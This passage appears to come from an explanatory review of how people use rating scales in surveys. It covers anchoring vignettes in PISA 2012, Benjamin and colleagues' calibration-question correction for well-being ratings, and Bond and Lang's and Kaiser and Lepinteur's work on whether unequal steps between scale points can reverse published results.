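The researchers then looked at how the two scales related to maths achievement and to students' reports of two teaching styles. Teacher-directed instruction includes asking questions to check that students have understood, and student-oriented instruction includes giving different work to students who are struggling. The figures are standardised regression weights, so a weight of 0.10 means that a student one standard deviation higher on the scale is predicted to be a tenth of a standard deviation higher on the outcome.

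| Link | Raw | Two vignettes | Three vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher support and maths | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Classroom management and maths | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Classroom management and student-oriented instruction | 0.06 | −0.01 | −0.05 |

The other three links with teaching styles weakened, the strongest from 0.38 to 0.18. He and colleagues consider the new pattern more plausible because they expected good teaching to go with better maths results, and classes to be harder to control when students do different things. They think the links weakened because vignette scoring removed the effect of response habits that had inflated correlations between self-reports.

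One choice in the analysis may have raised the correlation between teacher support and maths scores. Students who gave tied or reversed vignette ratings often had a range of possible codes, and He and colleagues gave them the highest. On the questionnaire, higher numbers meant stronger disagreement and so less support, and the researchers reversed the direction only after the rescoring. This suggests that the highest code meant the least support. If so, students with tied or reversed ratings were recorded as having the least supportive teachers their answers allowed. Since students who reversed the vignettes were also worse at maths, this alone would raise the correlation. The researchers tried the lowest codes when testing comparability but reported the links with maths only for the highest.

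He and Van de Vijver were more cautious about a similar result. They studied teacher support among 39,045 students in Spain, Portugal and seven Latin American countries. The correlations with maths ranged from −0.10 to 0.04 before rescoring and from 0.13 to 0.19 after it. But a slightly negative correlation is plausible, because teachers may give the most help to struggling students. The researchers concluded they had no evidence that the rescored answers were more valid.

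The researchers also corrected for choosing extreme answers and, separately, for overclaiming, which they measured by asking students how well they knew maths concepts that don't exist. Unlike the vignettes, both corrections made averages comparable by the researchers' standard, but they hardly changed the correlations with maths.

### The same ratings in every score

Von Davier, Shin, Khorramdel and Stankov (2018) argue that vignette scoring can itself create correlations. A rescored answer depends on the student's vignette ratings as well as on the self-report. Anything that affects those ratings, such as reading skill or care in answering, therefore also affects every scale rescored with them.

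In this invented example, eight students rate their sense of belonging at school and their interest in maths, and then rate one vignette. Higher numbers mean stronger agreement. With one vignette, an answer gets code 1 if it is below the student's vignette rating, 2 if it is equal and 3 if it is above.

| Student | Belonging | Interest | Vignette | Belonging, rescored | Interest, rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
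| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The correlation is 0 between the raw answers and 0.5 after rescoring. Students 5 to 8 rated the vignette one category higher, perhaps because they skimmed it, so they lost a point on both scales.

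Generous raters should normally give themselves higher ratings too, but students 5 to 8 gave the same self-ratings as students 1 to 4. To argue that students 5 to 8 are generous raters and that rescoring revealed a real correlation, one would have to assume that they were also worse off on both scales, by just enough to hide their generosity.

False correlations can appear even if response consistency and vignette equivalence both hold. Let a and b be a student's true levels on two subjects, d the student's shift in scale use, and e a random error in rating the vignette. Subtracting the vignette rating from each answer, which is roughly what the recode does, gives

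first scale: (a + d) − (d + e) = a − e

second scale: (b + d) − (d + e) = b − e.

The shift disappears, but both scales now contain the same error. Suppose a and b are unrelated and each have variance 1, and d and e each have variance 0.5. The raw answers have a false correlation of 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 because they share d, and the rescored answers have the same false correlation because they share e. In this simple case, the correction reduces false correlation only if students differ more in scale use than they err in rating the vignettes.

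The same thing happens within a single scale, since its four questions share one set of vignette ratings. In He and Van de Vijver's data, rescoring raised the average reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of the teacher support scale from 0.77 to 0.90. For four questions with an average correlation of r, alpha is about 4r/(1 + 3r), so r must have risen from about 0.46 to 0.69. Subtracting one random number per student from all four answers would have had the same effect if the number's variance were about three quarters of a single answer's variance. Higher reliability is therefore poor evidence that a correction has worked.

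Random error can't explain the new correlations with maths, because it would leave them near zero, so the vignette ratings must be related to maths achievement. Across the 64 cultures, average maths achievement correlated at 0.65 with how harshly students rated the least supportive teacher and at 0.72 with how harshly they rated the worst classroom manager. For the two best teachers, the correlations were only 0.08 and 0.04.

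He and colleagues take this as evidence that high-achieving cultures have higher standards. But students with higher standards should also rate good teachers lower, unless those teachers are so good that nearly everyone agrees about them. Students who read carelessly or agree with most statements would produce the same pattern, because they would rate bad teachers too high and good ones about right. Ratings also varied more within low-achieving cultures, which could mean that more students there were guessing or that their schools have less uniform standards.

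### Swapping the vignettes

He and colleagues also rescored teacher support with the classroom management vignettes, and classroom management with the teacher support vignettes. Both scales then met their standard for comparing averages, even though the vignettes were about the wrong topic. They suggest that the two sets of vignettes remove similar response styles. The same result would also be expected if adding any common element to all four answers improved the model's fit.

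The two sets of vignettes gave different scores. When the same scale was rescored with the set that matched its topic and with the set that didn't, students' scores correlated at only 0.44 to 0.48, and country averages at 0.51 to 0.72. He and colleagues concluded that one set of vignettes can't serve every scale, which counts against rescoring 12 scales with two sets. *A Note on Construct Validity of the Anchoring Method in PISA 2012* also found that the rescored scales grouped into different underlying dimensions from the raw ones. This may be because the correction worked or because the rescored scales share an error.

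### The case for the vignettes

The best evidence in defence of vignette scoring is that it weakened the correlations between teacher support and teaching styles. PISA did not rescore the teaching-style questions with the vignettes, so vignette error could have entered these correlations only through the support scores. In the nine countries that He and Van de Vijver studied, the average correlation between teacher support and teacher-directed instruction fell from 0.62 to 0.18. If rescoring had only added noise, the correlation would have fallen to about 0.32 (0.62 × 0.52), since raw and rescored support correlated at 0.52 in the 64-culture study. The further drop suggests that students who rated the invented teachers generously also gave higher answers about teaching styles, and that rescoring removed some of this shared habit. The estimate is rough because it applies a figure from 64 cultures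 to nine countries.

Using separate vignettes for each scale would answer part of the criticism, because random errors in one set would no longer affect the other scales. But poor readers would still misread both sets, and the questions within each scale would still share errors. Separate vignettes would also at least triple the number of questions, as He and colleagues note. According to *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes*, Marksteiner and colleagues found that rescoring made PISA answers more comparable on some subjects but not on others.

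PISA still used vignettes in its 2015 student questionnaire, where it described three students with different levels of motivation and asked how motivated each one was. These vignettes at least described students, whereas the earlier ones had described teachers.

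## Grey circles and memory vignettes: measuring how each person uses a 0-100 scale

Rescoring 12 PISA scales with two sets of vignettes about teachers makes sense only if students have much the same rating habits from one subject to another. To measure such habits directly, Benjamin and colleagues asked American online workers to rate their own lives, as well as grey circles, curvy lines and short descriptions of situations. Everyone rated the same circles and descriptions, so differences in the ratings show how each person uses the scale.

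### The survey

The researchers recruited people in 2022 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Of the 5,970 who finished the survey, 3,358 gave the demographic details the analysis needed and passed strict checks for careless answers. They were younger than the average American and more likely to have a degree. 12% were outside the labour force, compared with 38% of Americans, so more of them were employed (78%, against 58%) and more were unemployed apart from their Mechanical Turk work (10%, against 4%).

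Each person rated 33 aspects of their life over the past year, such as life satisfaction, happiness, physical health and not feeling anxious. They used a slider that ran from 0 ("lowest level possible") to 100 ("highest level possible") and started at 50. The button to confirm a rating appeared only after the person had moved the slider.

The survey also contained 18 calibration questions, nine visual and nine based on vignettes. The visual ones asked how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was and how large a region was on an invented continent. The researchers avoided properties with a natural unit, such as the percentage of a circle that is shaded, and properties people think of as good or bad. The vignettes were about memory, access to information and living somewhere unspoiled by crime. The questions came in threes, with a low, a medium and a high example on the same screen.

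King and colleagues had avoided asking people to picture themselves in a vignette, but Benjamin and colleagues asked respondents to do this and to imagine that everything else in their lives stayed the same.

### What a circle can reveal

Deaton's objections about empathy, imagination and missing details don't apply to grey circles. People's eyesight and screens differ, but these differences only add noise as long as they are unrelated to what is being studied.

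Circles can detect only the habits a person brings to every question, which the researchers call general scale use. Suppose someone adds 6 points to every rating and another 4 when rating their life. Their circle ratings will reveal only the 6 points, so their corrected life satisfaction score will still be 4 points too high. Vignettes about life satisfaction could in principle reveal all 10.

People who rated the visual items higher on average also tended to rate their own lives higher, but the correlation was only 0.12. The standard deviations of the two sets of ratings also had a correlation of 0.12. A satisfied person has no obvious reason to see a circle as darker, so the researchers take these correlations as evidence of general scale use. True differences in well-being lower the correlations, but figures this low could also mean that the circles capture only a small part of the scale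 use that matters.

For the vignettes, the correlations were 0.39 for averages and 0.46 for standard deviations. This may be because people rate memory and crime more like the way they rate their lives, or because a person with a good life imagines a better version of the vignette. In a follow-up survey, the researchers tried similar vignettes about other people's lives and found nearly identical correlations. They suspect that people imagine missing details to about the same extent whether or not anyone tells them to, so the comparison does not rule out the second explanation.

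### The assumptions

The method needs four assumptions:

1. Any person's ratings are a straight-line function of any other person's, with a positive slope.
2. Each calibration question shows everyone the same thing.
3. A person uses the scale for a well-being question as they do, on average, for the calibration questions.
4. Random errors in the answers are unrelated to one another, to people's stretches, to their well-being and to characteristics such as income.

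The first assumption can fail for life satisfaction, as it did when two respondents put John and Carry in opposite orders. It holds up well for the calibration questions. The researchers plotted one group's average ratings of the 18 items against another's, for example men's against women's, and the points lay close to a straight line, with correlations of 0.95 or more. Individuals' answers were noisier, and people put a set of three items in the intended order only 68% of the time.

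The third assumption generalises response consistency, which King and colleagues required only for vignettes on the same subject as the self-assessment. It allows well-being to influence scale use. If a good mood makes someone happier and also makes them give higher numbers to everything, the circle ratings will reflect the second effect, and the correction will remove only that effect.

Together, these assumptions lead to the model

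report = 60 + shift + stretch × (common-scale rating − 60 + perception error) + slip.

The perception error covers differences in how people judge what they are rating. The slip, or trembling-hand error, covers careless movements of the slider and any quirks in how a person answers that particular question. The centre is about 60 because people's shifts and stretches are uncorrelated at that point.

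The shifts have a standard deviation of 7.87 points, and 95% of the stretches lie between 0.4 and 1.6. The errors are just as important. Perception errors have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and slips have a standard deviation of about 16 points, roughly twice that of the shifts.

### One respondent

Suppose that a respondent called Dana rates three calibration items whose average ratings in the whole sample are 40, 60 and 80. Dana gives them 46, 63 and 92. The best-fitting straight line rises by 1.15 points for every point on the common scale and passes through 67 where the average rater says 60. Dana's estimated stretch is therefore 1.15 and her shift is 7. If she rates her life satisfaction at 90, her common-scale rating is

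60 + (90 − 60 − 7) / 1.15 = 80.

But Dana's three answers contain errors. If those errors are as large as the ones in the study, three questions spaced like these estimate her stretch with a standard error of about 0.6, which is twice the standard deviation of people's actual stretches. Her real stretch could easily be 0.6 or 1.7, and an answer of 90 would then mean 98 or 74 on the common scale. Her shift has a standard error of about 10 points, so that estimate is also little more than a guess.

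Even with 18 questions, the study estimated the average person's stretch with a standard error of 0.27. These errors don't cancel out across people, because the formula divides by the stretch. For example, suppose several people with no shift and a true stretch of 1 report 90. If the researchers estimate half of their stretches at 0.73 and half at 1.27, the corrected ratings are 101 and 84, which average 92.5 instead of 90. An estimate of 0.1 would produce a corrected rating of 360. Surveying more people doesn't help, since each new person's stretch is just as uncertain.

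Benjamin and colleagues therefore correct four statistics that researchers usually want from well-being data, instead of correcting each person's ratings. The four are the average, the variance, the covariance with a characteristic such as income, and the covariance between two well-being questions.

### Correcting an average

The error in a raw average follows from the model. Random errors average zero, so they drop out. Write w for the common-scale rating. Then

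average report = 60 + average shift + average of (stretch × w) − 60 × average stretch.

By definition, the average shift is 0 and the average stretch is 1, so the two 60s cancel and only the average of stretch × w remains. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which gives

average report = average w + Cov(stretch, w).

In this sample the covariance was slightly negative for life satisfaction, meaning that people with better lives tended to use a little less of the scale. The correction raised average life satisfaction from 65.9 to 66.9. It also raised the averages for happiness and for feeling that one's activities are worthwhile by about 1 point, but did not change the average for anxiety.

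The researchers estimate these averages without dividing by anyone's stretch. They first subtract each person's average calibration rating from their well-being rating. This cancels the shift and leaves, apart from errors, the stretch multiplied by the distance between the person's well-being and the average calibration item. They then estimate how this distance varies with the stretch across the whole sample.

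This calculation replaces each person's noisy measured stretch with the value expected given the noise. For example, a measured stretch of 0.3 is probably an underestimate, and the study's figures imply an expected value of about 0.6. In simulations, this approach showed no detectable bias with as few as three calibration questions per person, if the survey had enough respondents. The researchers based the simulations on their own model, though they also tried some departures from it.

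### Why anxiety changes more than life satisfaction

Economists most often use well-being data to study how satisfaction varies with income, marriage or employment. For these comparisons, Benjamin and colleagues calculate a benchmark for each person, which is the rating someone with average well-being would give if they had that person's shift and stretch. They then subtract the benchmark from the person's actual rating. Dana's benchmark for life satisfaction is 60 + 7 + 1.15 × 6.9 = 75, so her rating of 90 is 15 points above it.

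Subtracting the benchmark removes the shift but not all of the stretch, since Dana is really only 13 points above average. The remaining stretch distorts a comparison between married and unmarried people only if stretch and well-being are related differently in the two groups. When the researchers checked this with a second method that allows for such a difference, only nine of the 957 coefficients (29 characteristics for each of 33 well-being questions) changed detectably.

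The table shows how many points each characteristic adds to the rating, with the other characteristics held constant. Higher scores for "no anxiety" mean less anxiety.

| Characteristic | Life satisfaction, raw | Life satisfaction, corrected | No anxiety, raw | No anxiety, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 9.7 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Religious attendance, per step on a six-step scale | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
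| University degree | 2.1 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Unemployed | −8.3 | −9.2 | −7.7 | −7.0 |
| Income (log) | 5.1 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

For life satisfaction, the corrections are all smaller than a point, and the link with income doesn't change. For anxiety, the apparent benefit of marriage falls by a third and that of religious attendance by half.

The explanation lies in where the average answer falls on the scale. Compared with similar unmarried people, married people have shifts that are 1.24 points higher and stretches that are 0.06 lower. For a state that the average rater puts at w, married people will therefore give a rating that differs from unmarried people's by

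1.24 − 0.06 × (w − 60).

At 67, the average for life satisfaction, the higher shift and the smaller stretch partly offset each other, leaving a difference of 0.8 points. At 54, the average for "no anxiety", the difference is 1.6 points, and at about 81 it disappears. So a correction worked out for one question may not fit another, even if people's shifts and stretches are the same for both.

Together, the demographic characteristics explain only 7% of the variance in shifts and 14% in stretches. Two people of the same age, sex, income and education can therefore use the scale very differently. This matters little for comparing groups, because individual differences average out. But a model such as King and colleagues', which gives the same thresholds to everyone with the same recorded characteristics, will miss most of the variation in scale use.

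### Inequality and spurious patterns

The corrections made the largest difference to inequality in well-being, which researchers usually measure by the variance of people's answers.

| Question | Raw variance | Corrected variance |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 662 | 274 |
| Happiness | 606 | 264 |
| Worthwhile activities | 555 | 223 |
| No anxiety | 830 | 370 |

Roughly four-fifths of the reduction in variance comes from removing response errors, and one-fifth comes from adjusting for scale use. For life satisfaction, perception errors and slips account for about 313 of the 388 points removed. Scale use accounts for the other 75, about 11% of the raw variance.

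The 313 is as much an assumption as an estimate. Nobody knows the right answer to a question about someone's own life, so the researchers couldn't measure the errors in those answers and assumed they were as large as the errors in the calibration answers. The researchers think people probably misjudge their own lives more than they misjudge circles, in which case the corrected variances are still too high.

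Their follow-up survey, however, suggests that the borrowed figure is too large and that the variances may not have fallen by quite as much as the table shows. When people answered the same well-being questions twice, the part of their answers that fluctuated accounted for only about half of the total reduction. People hardly ever repeat a slip, so if slips were as common in well-being answers as in calibration answers, they alone should have accounted for about two-thirds of the reduction for life satisfaction.

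Differences in scale use can also make questions covary when their true answers are unrelated. Shifts alone give any two questions a covariance of about 62, the square of 7.87. Differences in stretch add about 0.084 × (first average − 60) × (second average − 60). This is +42 for questions with averages of 80 and 85, but −25 for averages of 80 and 45. Questions with high averages will therefore seem to belong together and to be opposed to questions with low averages.

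Psychologists often use factor analysis to look for a few dimensions behind many questions, and this pattern can look like a real dimension in the results. Benjamin and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the 33 raw ratings and found that the strength of each question's link to the second factor correlated at 0.67 with the question's average rating. They think this factor is an artefact of differences in stretch. Other researchers can check for the same correlation in their own data without asking calibration questions.

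### How general and how lasting the habits are

To find out how much of a person's scale use carries over between topics, the researchers asked 701 people 388 calibration questions on 60 topics. They tested how well a person's scale use on 59 of the topics predicted their scale use on the remaining one, after allowing for response errors. On average, general scale use explained about three-fifths of the variation. The other two-fifths was specific to the topic, so a correction based on general scale use would not remove it.

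The share rose to about three-quarters without the visual questions and the vignettes about public matters such as government corruption. Again, this may mean that people rate different aspects of life in similar ways, or that they read details from their own lives into all the vignettes.

General scale use also affects answers on other scales. People who gave higher ratings to the calibration questions on the 0-100 slider also tended to give higher ratings on all eight scales that the researchers borrowed from existing surveys, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.54. These scales ranged from yes-or-no questions to scales from 0 to 10.

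Some of these habits change within weeks. The researchers asked 2,472 people the original 18 questions again after a median of seven weeks. About 89% of the variance in stretches persisted, but only 55% of the variance in shifts did. Individual fixed effects therefore remove only part of the shift. If people's shifts rise when they get married or find work, researchers who follow the same people over time can mistake this for a rise in happiness.

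Randomised experiments don't automatically avoid the problem. Random assignment makes scale use similar in the two groups at the start, but a treatment such as psychotherapy might change how people use the scale. Even if it doesn't, people with larger stretches have more influence on the average result. If a treatment raises everyone's common-scale rating by 10 points, someone with a stretch of 1.5 will report a gain of 15 and someone with a stretch of 0.5 a gain of 5. Their average reported gain is still 10, but if only the first person benefits, it will be 7.5 instead of 5.

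### Checking the correction against height and weight

Oswald had asked students how tall they felt and then measured them. Benjamin and colleagues used the same idea to test their correction. Respondents rated their height on the 0-100 slider and, elsewhere in the survey, gave it in feet and inches. If the two answers differed only because of scale use and the model's random errors, a person one standard deviation taller than average should have a corrected rating one standard deviation above average.

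They rated themselves 0.49 standard deviations higher before the correction and 0.85 higher after it. For weight, the difference rose from 0.40 to 0.91. Results were similar for questions about air quality, crime and financial support from family.

This is the best evidence that the method works, but it doesn't isolate the effect of scale use. The corrected figure uses a standard deviation from which the researchers have already removed random error. Dividing by this smaller number raises the coefficient even if the correction for scale use does nothing. If the variance of the height ratings shrank by the same proportion as that of life satisfaction, removing random error alone would have raised the coefficient from 0.49 to about 0.76. For weight, it would have raised it from 0.40 to about 0.62, so the result for weight gives stronger support to the rest of the correction.

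### Two evaluations

The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes expert evaluations of working papers, commissioned two evaluations of the study in 2025. Kaiser (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being"*, called the method a major innovation but wanted it applied to more diverse and reliable samples. Prati (2025), in *Evaluation 2*, called the paper extraordinary. Both gave the paper an overall rating of 95 out of 100.

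According to The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), Kaiser's main concern was that perhaps no calibration question can satisfy both main assumptions, which are that people see the same thing and that they use the scale as they do for their own lives. Circles are more likely to satisfy the first, and vignettes about well-being the second. Kaiser also asked for a direct comparison with the older vignette model from King and colleagues, whose assumptions are neither weaker nor stronger overall, and for a version suited to surveys that follow people over time.

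Kaiser considered the small change in the coefficients for life satisfaction the most important result. If other studies find the same, earlier research on what makes people satisfied is more trustworthy than critics feared.

Prati's main worry was that few surveys have room for 18 extra questions, and it was unclear how well the correction would work with two or three. Prati suspected that this is one reason large surveys have made so little use of vignettes in 20 years. The correction needs at least two questions because it takes two points to draw a straight line. The researchers' simulations suggest that three can be enough for group statistics in a large sample, but Dana's example shows that three are far too few to correct one person's answer.

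The researchers were still revising the paper when they responded to the evaluations (Benjamin, 2025, *Authors' response to Unjournal (interim) evaluations*). They didn't reply point by point, but they singled out the question of how few calibration questions are enough.

### New data from a representative panel

The researchers presented results from the revised study at a workshop in March 2026. It uses the Understanding America Study, a nationally representative internet panel, and has about 10,000 respondents. They answered three vignettes about life satisfaction itself and three visual questions. The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary* (2026) gives these coefficients for life satisfaction, corrected with the life satisfaction vignettes:

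| Characteristic | Raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 2.49 | 3.46 |
| Unemployed | −5.83 | −7.21 |
| Income (log) | 3.65 | 5.93 |
| Married | 5.21 | 5.47 |

The income coefficient rises by 62%, whereas it did not change in the first study. This undercuts the reassuring conclusion Kaiser drew from the earlier results. The two studies used different samples and different calibration questions, so the table alone isn't enough to tell which difference caused the change.

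The rise means that richer people rated the vignettes lower than poorer people did. They may be stricter raters, in which case the correction should raise their scores. But a modest life may also look worse to someone used to more money. In that case, vignette equivalence fails and the corrected coefficient is too high.

Two of the researchers told the workshop that correcting for scale use could change the money value of unemployment by a factor of five. Economists calculate this value by dividing the unemployment coefficient by the income coefficient. With the coefficients in the table, the correction lowers the ratio by about a quarter, from 1.60 to 1.22, so the factor of five presumably comes from other estimates.

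In the new study, correction raised the correlation between rated and reported height from 0.49 to 0.60, and the correlation for weight from 0.23 to 0.51. Kaiser (2026), in *Comments on Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, listed the earlier checks of this kind among the paper's main results and told the workshop they were strong evidence that the correction improves measurement.

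Benjamin told the workshop that filling in the blanks is less harmful than the researchers had feared, unless people ignore the vignette entirely. To see how this could be true, suppose everyone sees a vignette as three-quarters what the text describes and one-quarter their own life, and everyone uses the scale the same way. A person at 80 sees a vignette at 60 as 65, and a person at 40 sees it as 55. Subtracting the vignette ratings puts the first person at +15 and the second at −15. The gap is 30 points instead of 40, but it has the right sign. Every gap shrinks by a quarter, so the ratio between the effects of income and unemployment stays correct. If people ignored the text completely, both would end up at 0.

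The argument is weaker if people use their own lives to fill in only some of a vignette's missing details. If a vignette states the character's income but not their health, respondents may imagine that the character's health is like their own. The correction would then shrink the estimated effect of health but not of income, so the ratio between the two effects would be wrong.

Neither study shows whether helping people, for example with cash, psychotherapy or bed nets, changes how they use scales. Kaiser pointed out that researchers still know nothing about this. Peter Hickman of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, worried that people who receive help might give higher ratings to please the researchers. Miles Kimball, one of the study's authors, suggested also asking participants about something measurable, such as their height, both on the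 slider and in ordinary units. If people who received therapy began to rate themselves as taller without having grown, and their ratings of circles stayed the same, the desire to please would be a likely explanation.

### Why the result is not "true" well-being

Benjamin and colleagues call the corrected figure common-scale well-being, meaning what the average respondent would report in the same state. They avoid calling it "true" well-being because that would suggest it is what society ought to care about.

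Using the average respondent's scale as the common scale is a convention. If the researchers had chosen someone with a stretch of 1.5, every difference between groups would have been 1.5 times as large. The ratio between the effects of unemployment and income would have stayed the same, because people's ratings are roughly straight-line functions of one another. But if the steps on the average respondent's scale are unequal, the steps on the common scale are unequal too.

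Economists often want to treat the ratings as a measure of utility, meaning how good a person's life is for that person. This requires three more assumptions. Respondents must understand the question as the researcher intends, which the authors say they often don't. A group's well-being must be an average of its members' utilities, or of some rescaled version of them. And the common scale must be the right rescaling.

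The last two assumptions are partly ethical. Suppose one policy raises a person from 20 to 30 on the common scale, and another raises a different person from 70 to 80. Judged by the average, the two policies are equally good. Someone who gives priority to the worst off will prefer the first, and calibration questions can't settle that disagreement. Kimball argued at the workshop that researchers could instead ask people directly how much inequality on such a scale they would accept. Researchers would still need the correction, because without it they can't tell whether the person reporting 20 is worse off than the one reporting 70.

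## Forty thousand re-estimated results: whether equal steps on a scale are equal steps in feeling

If the steps on a scale are unequal, averages can mislead even when everyone uses the scale in exactly the same way.

### Stretching the top of the scale

In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that we can almost never tell from answers such as "very happy" and "pretty happy" which of two groups is happier on average.

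| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if coded 1, 2, 3 | Average if coded 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| Group B | 30% | 45% | 25% | 1.95 | 2.45 |

Group A is happier if the steps are equal, but group B is happier if the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is more than twice the step below it. Both codings keep the answers in the same order, so we can't tell from the answers which one is right.

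Bond and Lang go further by treating happiness as continuous and allowing people in the same category to differ. Economists often place the two thresholds at 0 and 1 and look for the normal distribution that reproduces each group's answers. In the example, group A then has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.59, and group B has a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.83, so group A is still ahead. Replacing every level of happiness x with e^x keeps everyone in the same order but makes each step larger than the one below it, so 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The average of e^x is exp(mean + variance/2), which is 1.97 for group A and 2.19 for group B. Group B overtakes group A because its wider spread puts more people near the top, where the change stretches the scale most.

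A constant c sets the strength of the stretching. Replacing x with e^(cx) gives an average of exp(c × mean + c² × variance/2), and the ranking reverses once c exceeds twice the difference in means divided by the difference in variances, which is 0.37 here. If the group with the higher mean also has the wider spread, stretching the bottom of the scale reverses the ranking instead. Bond and Lang conclude that some transformation of this kind can always reverse the ranking unless the two spreads are exactly equal, which they almost never are in estimates from large samples.

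In a 2018 appendix, Bond and Lang found transformations that reverse nine well-known findings, including those on marriage, children and disability. They also tested whether different groups share one reporting function, assuming that happiness follows a normal or lognormal distribution. They rejected a shared function in every case where the data allowed a test.

### When no stretching can reverse the order

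Suppose a group C answers 20%, 50% and 30%. Compared with group B, more of its members are at least "pretty happy" (80% against 70%), and more are "very happy" (30% against 25%). The difference between the two averages is

0.10 × lower step + 0.05 × upper step,

which is positive whatever the sizes of the steps. Between groups A and B, the difference is 0.10 × lower step − 0.05 × upper step, which can have either sign. In general, no respacing of the categories can reverse a ranking if one group has at least as large a share as the other at or above every category, and a larger share for at least one. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance.

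This condition covers only changes to the spacing between categories. To rule out reversals however happiness is distributed within them, Bond and Lang need a much stronger condition. Nobody in the happier group may choose the bottom category, nobody in the other group may choose the top one, and the share of the happier group choosing the top category must be at least as large as the share of the other group choosing the middle one. None of the nine findings met this stronger condition.

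Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, replied using the Easterlin paradox, the observation that Americans' average happiness has not risen with national income. Between 1973 and 2006, higher national income was associated with fewer "very happy" people and, about half as strongly, with fewer "not too happy" people. If the steps between answers are equal, average happiness fell slightly as income rose. If the step up from "not too happy" is more than 2.11 times the step up to "very happy", average happiness rose. But even if the step up to "very happy" shrinks to nothing, the rise is not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

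Bond and Lang did obtain a significant rise, because their method lets happiness vary with income inside each category. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals highly speculative. Their criticism is fair because the answers contain no direct information about differences inside a category, but assuming there are none is also a guess. That assumption is safer with eleven categories than with three.

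### How unequal the steps are

A possible reversal matters little if nobody uses the scale in the way it requires. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, therefore measure how unequal a set of steps is:

C = standard deviation of the steps / largest possible standard deviation.

C is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. On a three-category scale, groups A and B tie when the upper step is twice the lower one, which gives C = 0.33.

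In April 2026 the researchers surveyed 1,127 people in Britain and the United States online. After rating their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, respondents spaced sliders along a line, one for each possible answer, to show how far apart they had taken the answers to be. The sliders for 0 and 10 were fixed, the others started in random positions, and respondents had to spend at least a minute on the task. Among the 883 who passed the checks, average C was 0.17 after a correction for people who moved the sliders only part of the way. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few had a C above 0.5.

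Sliders left in their random positions would have a C of about 0.3, so an average of 0.17 isn't negligible. But people put the wide gaps in different places, which partly cancel in group averages, so the average spacing is probably more even than a typical person's. A more serious doubt is whether people can report this spacing at all, because someone who never thought about the distance from 6 to 7 may simply arrange the sliders neatly.

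Three other methods gave similar values of C. Kaiser and Lepinteur told a randomly chosen group to treat the scale as having equal steps. Comparing this group's answers with those of people who got no such instruction gave a C of 0.12. A study that asked people directly how large each step was also gave 0.12. Oswald's method of comparing ratings with measurable facts gave 0.14 for height and 0.17 to 0.24 for weight. Kaiser and Lepinteur treat values up to 0.20 as plausible. That limit comes mainly from 0-10 scales, and Kaiser and Vendrik suspect that scales with only three answers depart further from equal steps.

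### Re-estimating published results

Kaiser and Lepinteur then searched 30 leading economics journals for articles on well-being published between 2010 and May 2025. They found 97 suitable articles, 73 of which had usable data, and reproduced 28,522 coefficients from those 73. They added 23,104 coefficients from 16 articles about trust, risk, political preferences and other attitudes.

To test a coefficient on a 0-10 scale, they split the answers at each of the ten steps and estimated how the characteristic, such as marriage, affects the chance of answering above each split. The coefficient for any spacing is the sum of these ten effects, each multiplied by the size of its step. The researchers could therefore run the ten regressions once and search for the least unequal steps that bring the sum to zero. If no step has to become negative, the answer is

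smallest C = |b| / (R × √((K − 2) × V)),

where b is the ordinary coefficient, R the distance from the lowest code to the highest, K the number of categories and V the variance of the effects at the different splits. For groups A and B, b is 0.05, R is 2, K is 3 and the square root of V is 0.075, which again gives 0.33. Large effects are hard to reverse, and effects that differ a lot along the scale are easy to reverse.

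About 60% of the well-being coefficients can change sign under some spacing of the scale's steps, but only about 25% can under a plausible spacing. Plausible spacings can reverse almost none of the coefficients that the articles discuss and that are significant at the 5% level. Results from natural experiments are also harder to reverse than others. In the five most prestigious journals, 41% of well-being coefficients can change sign under some spacing, compared with 44% to 58% of those for the other attitudes, so the problem isn't unique to happiness.

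The 25% is a worst case, because the researchers look for the most damaging spacing for each coefficient separately, and a spacing that reverses one may strengthen another. The true spacing would probably reverse far fewer. Also, 81% of the coefficients belong to control variables that the articles never printed. But the researchers assume that the groups being compared space their answers alike, so their method can't detect errors from differences in shift or stretch.

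Results with smaller original p-values are more likely to stay significant when the spacing between scale points changes. Of the discussed coefficients with p-values below 0.001, 95% stay below 0.05 under any spacing. Of those with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, about 85% can lose significance under a plausible spacing.

Kaiser and Lepinteur's summary of these results has changed more than the results have. The July 2025 abstract called statistical inference unreliable under modest departures from equal steps. The September 2025 abstract did not mention significance, and the June 2026 abstract calls inference "largely robust". The share of very strong results that survive any spacing rose only from 94% to 95%, and all three versions describe results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 as highly vulnerable. The share of signs that a plausible spacing can reverse rose from about 20% to 25%.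 "Largely robust" fairly describes the strong results but not those just below the 5% threshold.

### Trade-offs between unemployment and income

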